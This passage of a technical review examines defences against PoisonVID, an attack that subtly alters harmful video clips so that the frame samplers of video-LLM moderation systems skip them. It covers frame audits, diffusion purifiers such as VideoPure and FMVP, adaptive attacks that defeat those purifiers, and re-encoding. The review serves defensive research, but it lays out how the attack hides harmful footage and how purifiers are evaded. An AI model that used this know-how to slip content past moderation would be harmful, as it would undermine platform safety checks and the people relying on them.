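The comparison therefore has to happen before frame selection, when the full video is still available. If AdvIT's reported times are per frame, checking all 3,600 frames of a two-minute video would take 2 to 24 minutes. A faster option is to check only the 120 candidates, comparing each with the frame immediately before it in the original file. That would take 4 to 48 seconds and keep the compared frames a thirtieth of a second apart. It would solve the timing problem, but PoisonVID's repeated pattern would still go undetected.

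### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

No detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend AdvIT's comparison to VideoLLMs. The closest recent work is in related fields, and some of it is promising for detecting brief, obvious alterations.

*Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) distinguishes real footage from AI-generated footage, partly by scoring how natural the changes between adjacent frames are. On 400 real videos, inserting a black or white frame sharply lowered this score, while reversing or shuffling frames hardly affected it. A similar check would probably have caught the pictures that Hosseini and colleagues inserted to fool Google's service, because each picture causes two abrupt changes 40 milliseconds apart, whereas an ordinary cut causes only one. An inserted four-second harmful clip is harder to single out, because the changes at its start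 and end look like normal editing.

A system may not need a detector to handle isolated bad frames. *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) is about recognising re-uploaded videos. When an attacker blacked out one well-chosen frame per second, the matching score of an existing method fell by more than 60%, but by only 5% to 7% with a different way of selecting frames.

The statistical detector in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, not with neighbouring frames. Using the features that a classifier computes from the images, it checks whether the incoming features are unusually spread out or bunched together, and whether they react differently to added random noise. To set the threshold, it shuffles the two sets together many times and measures how large a difference arises by chance, so the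 defender can choose the false-alarm rate. On standard image datasets, it detected attacks almost every time with batches of ten images, for pixel changes half as large as PoisonVID allows. It also remained effective against the researchers' own adaptive attack.

USAD doesn't compare frames in order, so it doesn't need the alterations to change from frame to frame or the frames to be close together. A defender could apply it to the candidate pool, ten frames at a time. But the 120 candidates from a two-minute video make 12 batches, and at a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, 46% of clean videos would trigger at least one alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per video, the defender would have to lower the rate per batch to about 0.4%, which would make attacks harder to detect.

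Even that calculation is probably optimistic, because ten frames from one video are far more alike than ten randomly chosen images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can react to harmless differences between the batch and the reference set. A clean video filmed underwater might look as suspicious as an attacked one. A reference set built from batches of consecutive frames might help and would be worth testing.

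### Checking relevance scores

With prompt-guided sampling, the defender can also monitor the relevance scores, which PoisonVID has to change to work, whatever it does to the pixels. Cao and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of adjacent frames and logging all the scores, so that a sudden collapse is visible afterwards. They appear not to have tested either idea.

Both need little extra compute or storage, because the sampler already computes the scores and a log needs only 120 numbers for a two-minute video. Neither requires motion estimates. PoisonVID lowers the scores of harmful frames from between 0.81 and 0.99 to below 0.001, but this collapse is hard to recognise because the defender never has the unaltered clip for comparison. In the earlier example of a fight in a two-minute interview, the interview's frames should already score low under a question about violence, and the fight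 would normally cause a spike. The attack removes that spike, so the scores may look like those of an ordinary interview.

The check could still detect an attack that pushes the scores too low. If the interview's frames score around 0.02 and the fight's score 0.0002, the fight would be an obvious dip on a logarithmic scale. But an attacker who knew about the check could aim for 0.02 instead. This would weaken the attack little, because the fight's frames only have to score lower than the frames competing with them for selection.

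Comparing scores should work better when the surrounding footage is relevant to the question. In a boxing match, for example, four seconds with almost no relevance to fighting would be odd, although ordinary cuts to the crowd or an advertisement would also cause drops. A log of the scores is probably more useful for investigating attacks than for detecting them, because once a platform has found one attacked video, it can search the log for others with a similar pattern.

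### Auditing the discarded frames

Cao and colleagues also suggest inspecting a random sample of the frames that the sampler discarded. This appears to be untested too, but we can calculate how often it would work. If the sampler discarded D frames, h of them harmful, and the defender inspects n, the chance of finding at least one harmful frame is

1 − C(D − h, n) / C(D, n)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things from a. Return to the 136-second video with 136 candidate frames and a four-second harmful clip. The sampler keeps 32 frames and discards 104. In the PoisonVID tests, one or two of the four harmful frames typically survived selection, so suppose that the sampler kept one and discarded three. If the defender inspects ten of the 104, the chance of missing all three is

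(94 × 93 × 92) / (104 × 103 × 102) ≈ 0.74

so the audit finds at least one about 26% of the time. Better odds require many more frames:

| Discarded frames inspected | Chance of including a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 51% |
| 32 | 67% |
| 66 | 95% |

Spacing the inspected frames evenly is more efficient because the three harmful frames are next to each other in the list of discarded frames. Inspecting every third frame on that list takes 34 or 35 inspections and always includes a harmful one. Inspecting ten evenly spaced frames from a random starting point has about a 29% chance of including one, so spacing matters little in a small audit.

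These figures assume that the inspector recognises every harmful frame it receives. If it recognises 80% of them, the ten-frame random audit succeeds about 21% of the time. The relevance scorer can't serve as the inspector, because the attack has already fooled it. A separate image model or a human reviewer could inspect the frames, though a model's false alarms would add up over the ten frames, as they do under an any-hit rule.

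A 26% chance per video is more useful against repeat offenders. If an uploader posts ten such videos, auditing ten random frames from each has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful frame. The audit works however the attacker altered the pixels, and even if they didn't alter them. An attacker who knows about the audit can't predict which frames it will choose, but can use a shorter clip or try to find a pattern that fools both the inspector and the scorer. A human reviewer would be much harder to fool, because they can still recognise the event.

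## Purifying video with generative models: VideoPure and FMVP

A defender who can't tell which frames an attacker altered can purify all of them to remove any alterations before the video reaches the model. Purification doesn't need the alterations to differ between neighbouring frames, so it may also work against PoisonVID's repeated pattern. The leading purifiers use generative models, which produce new images or video. VideoPure (2025) and FMVP (2026) apply them to video, and in tests on short clips both undid most ordinary attacks while reducing clean accuracy only slightly. How well they resist attackers who know about them is much less certain, because testing this properly is difficult and expensive.

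### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is trained on real images with random noise added, and learns to predict that noise. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image emerges. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turned this process into a defence called DiffPure. DiffPure adds enough noise to an incoming image to mask the attacker's alteration while preserving the main content of the picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Because the model learned from ordinary images, the result should look like one, without the alteration.

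If x_a is the attacked image and ε is random noise, the noisy image is

x(t\*) = √α × x_a + √(1 − α) × ε

The defender sets the amount of noise by choosing t\*, a number between 0 and 1. As t\* rises, α falls from 1 (the unchanged image) towards 0 (only noise). Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never increases the statistical difference between clean and attacked images.

With a standard noise schedule, t\* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the typical noise is 0.32. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale can shift its value by only 0.06, about a fifth of the typical noise. At t\* = 0.3, α is about 0.39. The picture keeps only 63% of its strength and the noise rises to 0.78, so much of the detail disappears and the model has to generate a replacement.

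DiffPure must add enough noise to remove the attack without erasing the content. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise setting t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 improved its accuracy under one attack from 77% to 81%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91% to 89%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, was 71%, compared with 65% for the best comparable classifier trained on attacked images instead.

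### Why the early estimates were too high

Most of these attacks follow gradients. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). If a purifier processes the video before the model does, an attacker who knows about it should calculate the gradient through the purifier too. A diffusion purifier runs a large network many times, so the exact calculation needs a lot of memory.

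Researchers have therefore used shortcuts. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient using little memory but can introduce numerical errors. A cruder shortcut, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally but calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

Both shortcuts made DiffPure look much stronger than it was. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) calculated gradients directly through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 47%, compared with 74% under adjoint gradients and 81% under BPDA. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell to 24%, compared with 76% under BPDA. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and measured DiffPure's accuracy at 46%, so the lower estimate seems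 reliable. Newer work on image purifiers, such as *NADD* (2026), has adopted Lee and Kim's evaluation method.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA is misleading here. JPEG compression and blurring change their input only slightly, so an attacker loses little by ignoring them in the backward pass. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially, so ignoring it gives the attacker the wrong gradient directions.

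A small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much approximate gradients can weaken an attack, and why people still use them. An attack using them left a diffusion purifier at 69% accuracy, higher than before the attack. The researchers then attacked a weaker purifier with only nine steps, using gradients through the whole process, and worst-case accuracy fell to 14%. The weaker purifier explains some of the difference. But the second attack took two days on two A100 data-centre graphics processors for just 64 images. A video contains many more pixels than a single image, so the temptation to approximate is greater.

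### How VideoPure cleans a clip

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *VideoPure* that applying DiffPure to each frame separately damages clean videos. When they did this with two image diffusion models, an action classifier kept 86% of its clean accuracy with one and only 50% with the other. The classifier kept 94% when they used the same procedure with ModelScope, a diffusion model that generates video. VideoPure uses ModelScope unmodified, so the defender doesn't have to train anything.

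ModelScope's encoder first compresses each frame from 224 × 224 pixels to a 28 × 28 grid with four numbers per cell. VideoPure works on these grids and converts them back to pixels at the end.

It then adds noise through DDIM inversion, a technique in which the diffusion model predicts the noise that would lead from the clip to a noisier version. Because this noise isn't random, the denoising stage can retrace the path and recover much more of the original. But it also recovers the attack, and with plain inversion one classifier's accuracy under PGD was 37%. VideoPure therefore copies the first frame's predicted noise to all the other frames. Denoising then no longer retraces the path exactly, so it restores the clip's main structure but loses much of the fine detail, including the alteration. This change raised accuracy to 94%.

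VideoPure goes six steps into the noise, out of a possible 50. At each step on the way back, the diffusion model estimates what the clean clip looks like, and VideoPure adjusts the estimate to reduce

L = λ₁ × Σ ‖Warp(zᵢ₊₁) − zᵢ‖ − λ₂ × ‖z − z_in‖

Here z is the estimate, zᵢ is its i-th frame, and z_in is the encoded input. "Warp" shifts a frame's contents back along the estimated motion, much as AdvIT does, so the first term is small when neighbouring frames are consistent with that motion. The second term favours estimates that differ from the input, which may contain an attack. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

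The motion term contributed little. Removing it made no difference under PGD. The other attack, TT, combines gradients from shuffled copies of a clip. Under TT, the term raised accuracy from 51% to 55% when the attacker didn't know about the purifier, and lowered it from 82% to 80% when the attacker did.

The six steps and the final result give seven cleaned versions of the clip. The classifier labels each, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Voting did slightly better than the best single version, by two percentage points under PGD.

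### VideoPure's results, and a warning sign in them

Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure on action recognition, using 101 short clips from the UCF-101 dataset and 100 from Kinetics-400. They used two classifiers, Non-local Network and SlowFast, which each took 32 frames as input. Both had labelled every chosen clip correctly, so accuracy was 100% without an attack or a defence. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

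The comparison included temporal shuffling, a defence that puts the frames in random order to spoil alterations that depend on the original order. These are averages over the four pairings of dataset and classifier, in percent:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, unaware | TT, unaware | PGD with BPDA | EOT with BPDA | PGD with DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | 7 | – | – | – |
| Temporal shuffling | 94 | 81 | 8 | 7 | 4 | – |
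| DiffPure | 96 | 89 | 75 | 76 | 48 | 70 |
| VideoPure | 95 | 85 | 63 | 95 | 95 | 76 |

In the last three columns, the attacker knows about the defence. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over repeated runs to cope with a defence's randomness. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced a way to calculate gradients through a diffusion purifier in segments, which saves memory.

Temporal shuffling shows why adaptive attacks matter. It defends almost as well as VideoPure against a PGD attacker who is unaware of it, but is nearly useless against one who accounts for it. Even TT, which isn't adapted to the defence, defeats it, because TT's alterations already work on shuffled clips.

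VideoPure's row has the opposite problem, with higher accuracy against PGD attackers who knew about the defense than against those who didn't. This shouldn't happen if the adaptive attack works properly, because an attacker can always ignore what they know. In one pairing, accuracy was 100% under the adaptive attack but 96% on unmodified clips, so the attack was apparently pushing some clips back towards the right label.

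Allowing larger pixel changes makes the problem clearer. When Jiang and colleagues raised the limit from 4 to 16, accuracy under the unaware attack fell from 94% to 73%, as one would expect, but accuracy under the adaptive attack stayed at 100%. VideoPure's real accuracy at that limit can't be more than 73%, since an attacker who knew about the defense could still use the unaware attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on screenshots for AI agents, reports the same check using gradients that pass through every denoising step. The accuracy of its two purifiers fell to 30% and 35% when the limit reached 128.

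The likely cause is BPDA, which ignores the adjustment step. That step itself follows a gradient, so an exact attack has to calculate the gradient of a gradient. *TARO* (2026) argues that an attack on such a purifier isn't a true test if it treats the inner gradient as a constant. *CLIPure* (2025), which describes a purifier of this general type, concedes in an appendix that leaving out this part of the calculation had hidden how vulnerable the purifier was.

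The DiffAttack column supports this explanation. DiffAttack estimates gradients more accurately than BPDA, and it was the only adaptive attack in the table to beat unaware PGD in all four pairings. Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 30 clips, where VideoPure kept 73% accuracy and DiffPure 27%, but they again used BPDA. One part of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours per clip, which explains the small sample.

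A fairer summary uses only the most successful attack in each pairing. VideoPure's average accuracy is then about 61%, compared with 48% for DiffPure. The 61% is an upper limit, and a stronger attack would probably lower it.

VideoPure is also faster than DiffPure, taking 8.5 seconds per clip compared with 37.8 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. A quicker version of DiffPure took 3 seconds but was a much weaker defense.

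### How FMVP rebuilds a masked clip

*FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. An attacked clip and its clean original are almost identical, so a network trained to turn one into the other can do well while changing very little, leaving the alteration in place. FMVP prevents this by first destroying part of the clip.

It replaces a random selection of the clip's pixel values with noise:

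x₀ = m × x_a + (1 − m) × ε

The mask m is 1 for each value that FMVP keeps and 0 for each that it replaces. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 20% to 60% range used in training is the share of values kept or replaced. Accuracy was best at a ratio of 50% to 60%, so under either reading FMVP keeps roughly half the values at that setting.

FMVP then fills the gaps using flow matching, an alternative to diffusion that moves from noise to data along a path that is as straight as possible. If x₁ is the clean clip, the points on the path are

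x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

and the direction of travel is x₁ − x₀ all the way along. During training, where the clean clip is available, a network learns to predict this direction from x_t. In use, FMVP starts at the masked clip and takes ten short steps in the directions that the network predicts. Diffusion paths curve, so they generally need more steps.

Tang and colleagues also changed the training objective so that errors in coarse features count more than errors in fine detail. They reason that a video's content is mostly coarse and that alterations are mostly fine. Masking helped more than this objective. Under the strongest attack they tried, masking alone gave 24% accuracy, the objective alone 16%, and both together 32%.

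Unlike VideoPure, FMVP needs training. Two versions were trained on clips altered by specific attacks, PGD and CW (which searches for the smallest change that fools the model). The third, trained only on clean clips and noise, is the most relevant in practice because a defender rarely knows which attack is coming.

### FMVP's results under a stronger attack

The tests used 500 clips from each of two action datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. Besides temporal shuffling and DiffPure, the comparison included defence patterns, which overlay a fixed pattern on the video to obscure an attacker's changes, and FlowPure, which uses flow matching without a mask. It did not include VideoPure.

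These results are for a classifier called C3D. Clean accuracy is for UCF-101 in the PGD test, and the other columns are averages over both datasets, in percent:

| Defence | Clean | PGD | CW | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shuffling | 92 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 5.5 |
| Defence patterns | 94 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 20 |
| DiffPure | 84 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 8.5 |
| FlowPure | 94 | 79 | 80.5 | 14 |
| FMVP, trained without attacks | 96 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 32 |

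The PGD and CW attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. FMVP trained on PGD reached 87.5% against PGD, and FMVP trained on CW reached 89.5% against CW. Clean accuracy for the same defence varies by a few points between the tests, so small differences in that column mean little. The attack columns give the share of successfully attacked clips that purification restored, which is a slightly different measure from VideoPure's.

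*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an adaptive attack designed for diffusion purifiers. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over many random runs, as EOT does, can leave an attack with no useful direction because the gradients conflict, so their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to break. Every defence in the comparison lost most of its effect against it. FMVP restored about a third of the clips with one classifier and 29.5% with a second, I3D.

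DiffPure's results show how much the choice of attack matters. On UCF-101, with pixel changes of up to 8, it kept 41% accuracy under PGD with BPDA in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but 8% under DiffHammer in Tang and colleagues' tests. The classifiers and settings differ, but VideoPure's 95% accuracy under BPDA is still weak evidence of how it would perform against DiffHammer, and no published test appears to have tried that combination.

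FMVP's 32% is probably too high as well. To save memory, Tang and colleagues calculated the attack's gradients through a four-step version of the purifier, then tested the altered clips on the ten-step version. This mismatch may have weakened the attack, but it doesn't invalidate the result, because Lee and Kim's attack on DiffPure also used a shortened purifier and worked well. The attack on FMVP also averaged over only five random runs per step, while Lee and Kim used 20.

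FMVP can also detect attacks, because the network tends to predict a larger first step for altered clips. The detection AUC was 0.98 for PGD and 0.79 for CW, which makes smaller changes. The paper doesn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep that step small.

On an RTX 4090, FMVP took 1.44 seconds per clip and DiffPure took 35.9. FMVP's clips had 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, an eighth as many pixels as VideoPure's clips, so the running times don't show whether FMVP or VideoPure is faster.

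### Uploading the same video again

FMVP draws a new mask for every run, so the same attacked clip can be misclassified on one run and classified correctly on the next. Wang and colleagues point out that testing each input once underestimates the risk from an attacker who can retry. If the defended classifier gets an attacked clip right 90% of the time, an attacker who uploads it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one wrong answer.

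*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) concludes that diffusion purification fails once tests allow for randomness and repeated attempts. It also argues that a gradient attack through the purifier mostly makes the diffusion model produce the images the attacker wants, rather than attacking the classifier. If so, what the purifier has learned about normal images offers less protection than DiffPure's design assumes.

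VideoPure has an advantage here because it uses no randomness, so the same file always gets the same result. A platform could give FMVP the same property by seeding its mask the way Lee proposed seeding sampling times, but this would have the same weakness to edited copies as Lee's method.

### From short clips to selected frames

Both papers tested classifiers rather than VideoLLMs. The classifier received every frame of a short clip, with the action visible in most or all of them, and chose from a fixed list of labels. Neither paper selected frames according to a user's question, so the results don't cover omission. Zhu and colleagues later tried VideoPure and DiffPure with VideoLLMs, but on frames the sampler had already chosen.

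To stop PoisonVID from hiding a clip, a purifier would have to clean the candidate pool before the scorer processes it. At VideoPure's reported speed, the 120 candidates from a two-minute video would need four batches of 32 and take about 34 seconds. Cleaning all 3,600 frames would take about 16 minutes. A platform that checked a million such videos a day would need nearly 400 graphics cards running continuously just to clean the candidates.

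The candidate frames are also too far apart for VideoPure's motion estimates, as they are for AdvIT's, and cleaning a few consecutive frames around each would multiply the computation. Using the purified frames only for scoring and passing the original frames to the VideoLLM could limit the damage to clean accuracy. Scoring requires less detail, since the scorer has to recognise a fight, for example, but not read a number plate. But the original frames would still carry the attacker's pattern, which might affect the VideoLLM too.

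Purification doesn't defend against harmful footage that the attacker hasn't altered. A purifier should preserve an ordinary clip in the corner of the frame, because it is part of the picture, but it may fail to do so. At VideoPure's resolution, a window a fifth of the frame's height is about 45 pixels tall, which makes it fewer than six cells tall in the compressed grid, before any noise is added. Clean accuracy in action recognition wouldn't reveal such a loss, since the action usually fills much of the frame.

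## Scoring frames with several models, and six other defences tested against PoisonVID

VideoPure and FMVP cleaned clips for classifiers that received every frame. Cao and colleagues tested defences in a system where the attack targets frame selection. The current version of their PoisonVID paper, first posted in September 2025 and expanded since, compares seven defences. The best one, scoring frames with several models instead of one, lowered the attack's success rate from 93.2% to 77.5%. In a separate test, shrinking the uploaded video lowered the rate much further.

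### The attack and the test videos

Cao and colleagues collected ten harmful clips in each of six categories: violence, crime, pornography, terrorism, scams and suicide. They changed each clip's pixel values by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and used the clips to replace four seconds in each of 200 harmless videos. They tested these videos on all 18 combinations of three prompt-guided samplers (DKS, AKS and FRAG) and six open VideoLLMs. The attack's average success rate was between 84% and 97% in every combination, and the rate for any single category never fell below 72%.

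The attacker in these tests couldn't query the target model or see its weights, and computed the alteration using BLIP in place of whatever scorer the sampler used. Random noise of the same strength did about as well as inserting the clip unaltered, so the effect depends on the alteration's pattern. In the paper's first version, the researchers also checked beforehand that the models recognised the harmful clips and judged the carrier videos harmless, which rules out a model that always answers "no".

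The comparison of defences is much narrower because, although it covers all six categories, it uses only one model, LLaVA-Video-7B. It also uses only one sampler, DKS, and the choice of sampler matters a lot.

### Which samplers lose the harmful frames

On 48 videos, AKS selected an average of 1.69 of the clip's four candidate frames when the clip was unaltered and 0.71 when it was altered. Uniform sampling selected 0.92 in both cases. A similarity-based sampler selected 1.52 when the clip was unaltered and 1.44 when it was altered, a difference within the noise.

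The alteration doesn't affect uniform sampling, yet the attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of videos when the models sampled uniformly. The average was 96.5%, compared with 89% to 91% for the three prompt-guided samplers. One harmful frame among 32 usually doesn't change a VideoLLM's answer, as the AAAI study found with unaltered clips. A platform that switched to uniform sampling would be slightly more vulnerable to PoisonVID.

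The next experiment tested whether the alteration has to match the scorer. Cao and colleagues made one version aimed at BLIP, which AKS uses, and one aimed at CLIP, which DKS uses, and tried both on 36 videos:

| Alteration aimed at | BLIP score of harmful frames | CLIP score of harmful frames |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (clean clip) | 0.994 | 0.287 |
| BLIP | 0.0002 | 0.285 |
| CLIP | 0.993 | −0.286 |

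Each version sharply lowered the score it was aimed at and barely changed the other. With AKS, the BLIP version removed 64% of the harmful frames the sampler would otherwise have kept, and the CLIP version removed none. With DKS, even the matching CLIP version removed only 13%, because DKS uses the score for its first picks and then spreads the rest over the timeline.

These tests mostly gave the sampler a caption of the harmful clip as its query. With a plainer question, such as whether the video contains violence, the BLIP version removed 73% of the harmful frames from AKS's selection, compared with 61% with the caption. The plainer question separates harmful frames from harmless ones less sharply, so it takes less suppression to push the harmful ones out.

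### The seven defences

These are the average success rates over the six categories, in percent:

| Defence | Purpose | Attack success | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2 | – |
| AdvIT | Compare neighbouring frames | 91.2 | 2.0 |
| PAD | Remove conspicuous patches from images | 91.0 | 2.2 |
| ComDefend | Compress and rebuild images | 87.3 | 5.9 |
| CD | Filter poisoned training data | 85.5 | 7.7 |
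| VLM-Det | Check the selected frames for harm | 85.2 | 8.0 |
| De-Pois | Detect poisoned training data | 84.5 | 8.7 |
| Ensemble relevance scoring | Score frames with several models | 77.5 | 15.7 |

The researchers estimate the standard error of a single category's result at about two percentage points, so the top two reductions are barely distinguishable from zero. With AdvIT, the attack did better on violent clips, at 95% instead of 93%.

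AdvIT fails because PoisonVID adds the same pattern to every frame of the clip. PAD fails because it looks for a patch, a small region that an attacker has changed heavily, whereas PoisonVID spreads a faint change over the whole picture. ComDefend probably fails because enough of the pattern survives its compression. Cao and colleagues say that ComDefend can't locate such a change either, but this explanation fits less well because ComDefend compresses the entire image and doesn't need to locate anything.

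CD and De-Pois were built to check training data, which PoisonVID doesn't alter. The researchers attribute the reductions of about eight points to a side effect of the tools, which filter out unusual-looking inputs. That would be a poor basis for a defence, since a filter that discards unusual frames could just as easily discard the harmful footage that the moderator needs.

VLM-Det adds a separate model that checks frames for harmful content. The paper says all the defences ran before sampling, but it also says this one checks the sampled frames. If the second description is right, VLM-Det can't recover a frame that the sampler left out, and it helps only when the sampler selected a harmful frame and the VideoLLM overlooked it. Running the same detector on random frames from the whole video would avoid this limit.

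The paper doesn't report clean accuracy or a false-alarm rate for any of the seven defences. This is a serious gap for VLM-Det, because a detector that flagged 8.6% of all videos at random, including harmless ones, would produce the same eight-point reduction.

### What the ensemble recovered

Ensemble relevance scoring combines the scores of several small vision-language models before ranking the frames. Suppose three scorers rate a fight at 0.0002, 0.9 and 0.9 because the attacker fooled only the first. The average is 0.6, which still puts the fight far above interview frames that score around 0.02. (Real scorers use different scales, so a system would have to adjust them before averaging.)

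The six categories contained 1,200 attacked videos. About 1,118 got past the undefended model and 930 got past the ensemble. If the ensemble caught everything the undefended model had caught, it also caught 188 of the 1,118 videos the undefended model missed, a harmful detection rate of about 17%. Including the videos the undefended model already caught, the system with the ensemble flagged 22.5% of all attacked videos.

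Even a perfect scorer wouldn't have caught everything. A cruder alteration, which barely lowers relevance scores, succeeded on 51% of videos with the same model and sampler. That is a reasonable estimate of how often the clip would go unreported even with its scores intact. On that estimate, the ensemble recovered 16 of the about 42 percentage points that a perfect scorer could have recovered.

Cao and colleagues say that the ensemble works because an alteration aimed at one scorer doesn't affect the others. This would make sense for AKS. But they tested the ensemble with DKS, which uses CLIP, and their experiment shows that an alteration aimed at BLIP leaves CLIP's score almost unchanged. Their explanation therefore doesn't make clear why adding more scorers to DKS would help.

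The attack's success with DKS is just as puzzling. In a test on 72 videos, the BLIP-aimed alteration removed no harmful frames from DKS's selection, yet in the main tests it raised the attack's success rate from roughly half to 93%. Similarly, the CLIP-aimed alteration removed no frames from AKS's selection but succeeded on 73% of videos, compared with 45% for the cruder alteration.

The alteration may also be disrupting the VideoLLM itself, which would make part of the effect suppression instead of omission. A small check with uniform sampling and Qwen3-VL gives some evidence against this, since the attack succeeded on 87.5% of videos whether the clip carried PoisonVID's pattern or another alteration at the same budget. But with success that high, there was little room for a difference to appear. The frame counts also come from a smaller reimplementation of the samplers, which may not match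 the main tests exactly.

The researchers conclude that hardening the VideoLLM's encoder doesn't help, because the evidence is gone before the encoder runs. That may be right for AKS, but their DKS results don't support it. Feeding the altered frames directly to the VideoLLM, without a sampler, would be an easy way to settle the question.

### Re-encoding the video on upload

Video platforms normally re-encode uploads, often at several resolutions, so a moderation model rarely receives the exact pixels that the attacker prepared. Cao and colleagues tested how well PoisonVID survives this with AKS. H.264 and H.265 are common compression formats, and a higher CRF number means stronger compression:

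| Processing on upload | Attack success | Harmful frames selected, of four | Relevance score of harmful frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downscaling to 360p | 46% | 1.85 | 0.482 |
| Stronger H.264 compression (CRF 32) | 77% | 1.52 | 0.061 |
| H.265 compression (CRF 28) | 82% | 1.28 | 0.049 |
| Milder H.264 compression (CRF 28) | 83% | 1.22 | 0.018 |
| No processing | 94% | 0.72 | 0.0002 |

After compression, the scores were still far below the 0.99 of a clean clip, but the sampler selected many of the harmful frames again. The sampler uses only the order of the scores, so the defender doesn't have to erase the alteration. If the competing frames in an interview score 0.02, raising a harmful frame's score from 0.0002 to 0.06 moves it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

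Downscaling works better because it averages neighbouring pixels, and PoisonVID's pattern depends on fine differences between them. Judging by Cao and colleagues' results, downscaling may have removed most of PoisonVID's advantage, leaving mainly the failures that an unaltered clip would cause anyway, although they say that most of the ranking stays poisoned even at 360p. AKS selected 1.85 harmful frames after downscaling, slightly more than the 1.69 it selected from unaltered clips in the other experiments. The remaining 46% success rate is also close to the cruder alteration's 20% to 45% with AKS, depending on the model.

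The 48-point reduction isn't directly comparable with the ensemble's 15.7, because AKS depends on the attacked score much more than DKS does. Downscaling takes little compute, and many platforms already do it. The paper doesn't measure how downscaling affects clean accuracy. The loss is probably small for a model that shrinks frames to 224 or 384 pixels anyway, but models that accept larger frames could lose small text and distant objects. A platform could avoid this by scoring the 360p copy and passing the selected frames to the VideoLLM at full resolution, although any effect of the alteration on the VideoLLM would then remain.

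### Keeping more frames

A larger frame budget should let more harmful frames through. The researchers tested this with AKS on pools of about 136 candidates:

| Frames kept | Harmful frames, unaltered clip | Harmful frames, altered clip | Harmful share of selection, altered clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 32 | 1.69 | 0.58 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2.86 | 1.31 | 2.0% |
| 128 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 2.5% |

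At 128 frames, the sampler keeps 94% of the pool, which leaves an attacker little selection to manipulate. But it also keeps so many harmless frames that the share of harmful ones barely rises. Cao and colleagues argue that whether a VideoLLM reports the content depends on this share. If so, a larger budget wouldn't help much, but this remains a prediction because they measured only which frames were selected here, not the models' answers. A more basic problem, shown in the first row, is that AKS with 16 frames missed the clip even when nobody had altered it.

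They also suggest randomising the budget, so that an attacker can't know how far to lower the scores, but they haven't tested this. Judging by the table, it would probably do little. A system that picked one of these four budgets at random would keep 60 frames on average, 1.29 of them harmful, which is almost the same as a fixed budget of 64. An attacker using PoisonVID also doesn't need to know the budget, because the attack lowers the scores as far as it can.

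### Attackers who know about the defence

Neither the seven defences nor re-encoding was tested against an adaptive attack. An informed attacker could target the extra models in the ensemble and VLM-Det. Re-encoding is even easier to anticipate, since anyone can upload a video and inspect what the platform produces. Cao and colleagues mention these attacks but didn't build them, and they conclude that no defence confined to relevance scoring can withstand attack.

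One of their own experiments suggests that fooling several scorers at once has a price. They computed a version of the alteration against the average of BLIP and CLIP and tested it on LLaVA-Video-7B:

| Sampler | Aimed at BLIP only | Aimed at BLIP and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DKS | 93% | 94% |
| AKS | 92% | 71% |
| FRAG | 91% | 81% |

With the same limit on pixel changes, the attack lost 21 points with AKS and 10 with FRAG when it targeted both scorers. This gives some hope that an ensemble makes attacks harder for an informed attacker, especially if its scorers are very different. But this version of the attack wasn't designed to defeat an ensemble, and it lost nothing with DKS, the only sampler on which the researchers tested an ensemble.

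They also suggest certified scoring, in which the scorer averages its results over many noisy copies of a frame to guarantee that small changes can't move the score far. For changes as large as PoisonVID's, even a weak guarantee would take so much noise that no scorer could recognise anything in the frame. A shift of 8 brightness levels in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image adds up to a distance of about 12.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Under the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise, keeping a score of 0.99 from falling below 0.02 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, nearly three times the range from black to white.

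### Counterattacking the alteration

Two other defences that Cao and colleagues name but didn't test come from research on CLIP. The first is the test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe introduced for image classification in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). They found that a little random noise moved CLIP's output less for an attacked image than for a clean one, which they call false stability.

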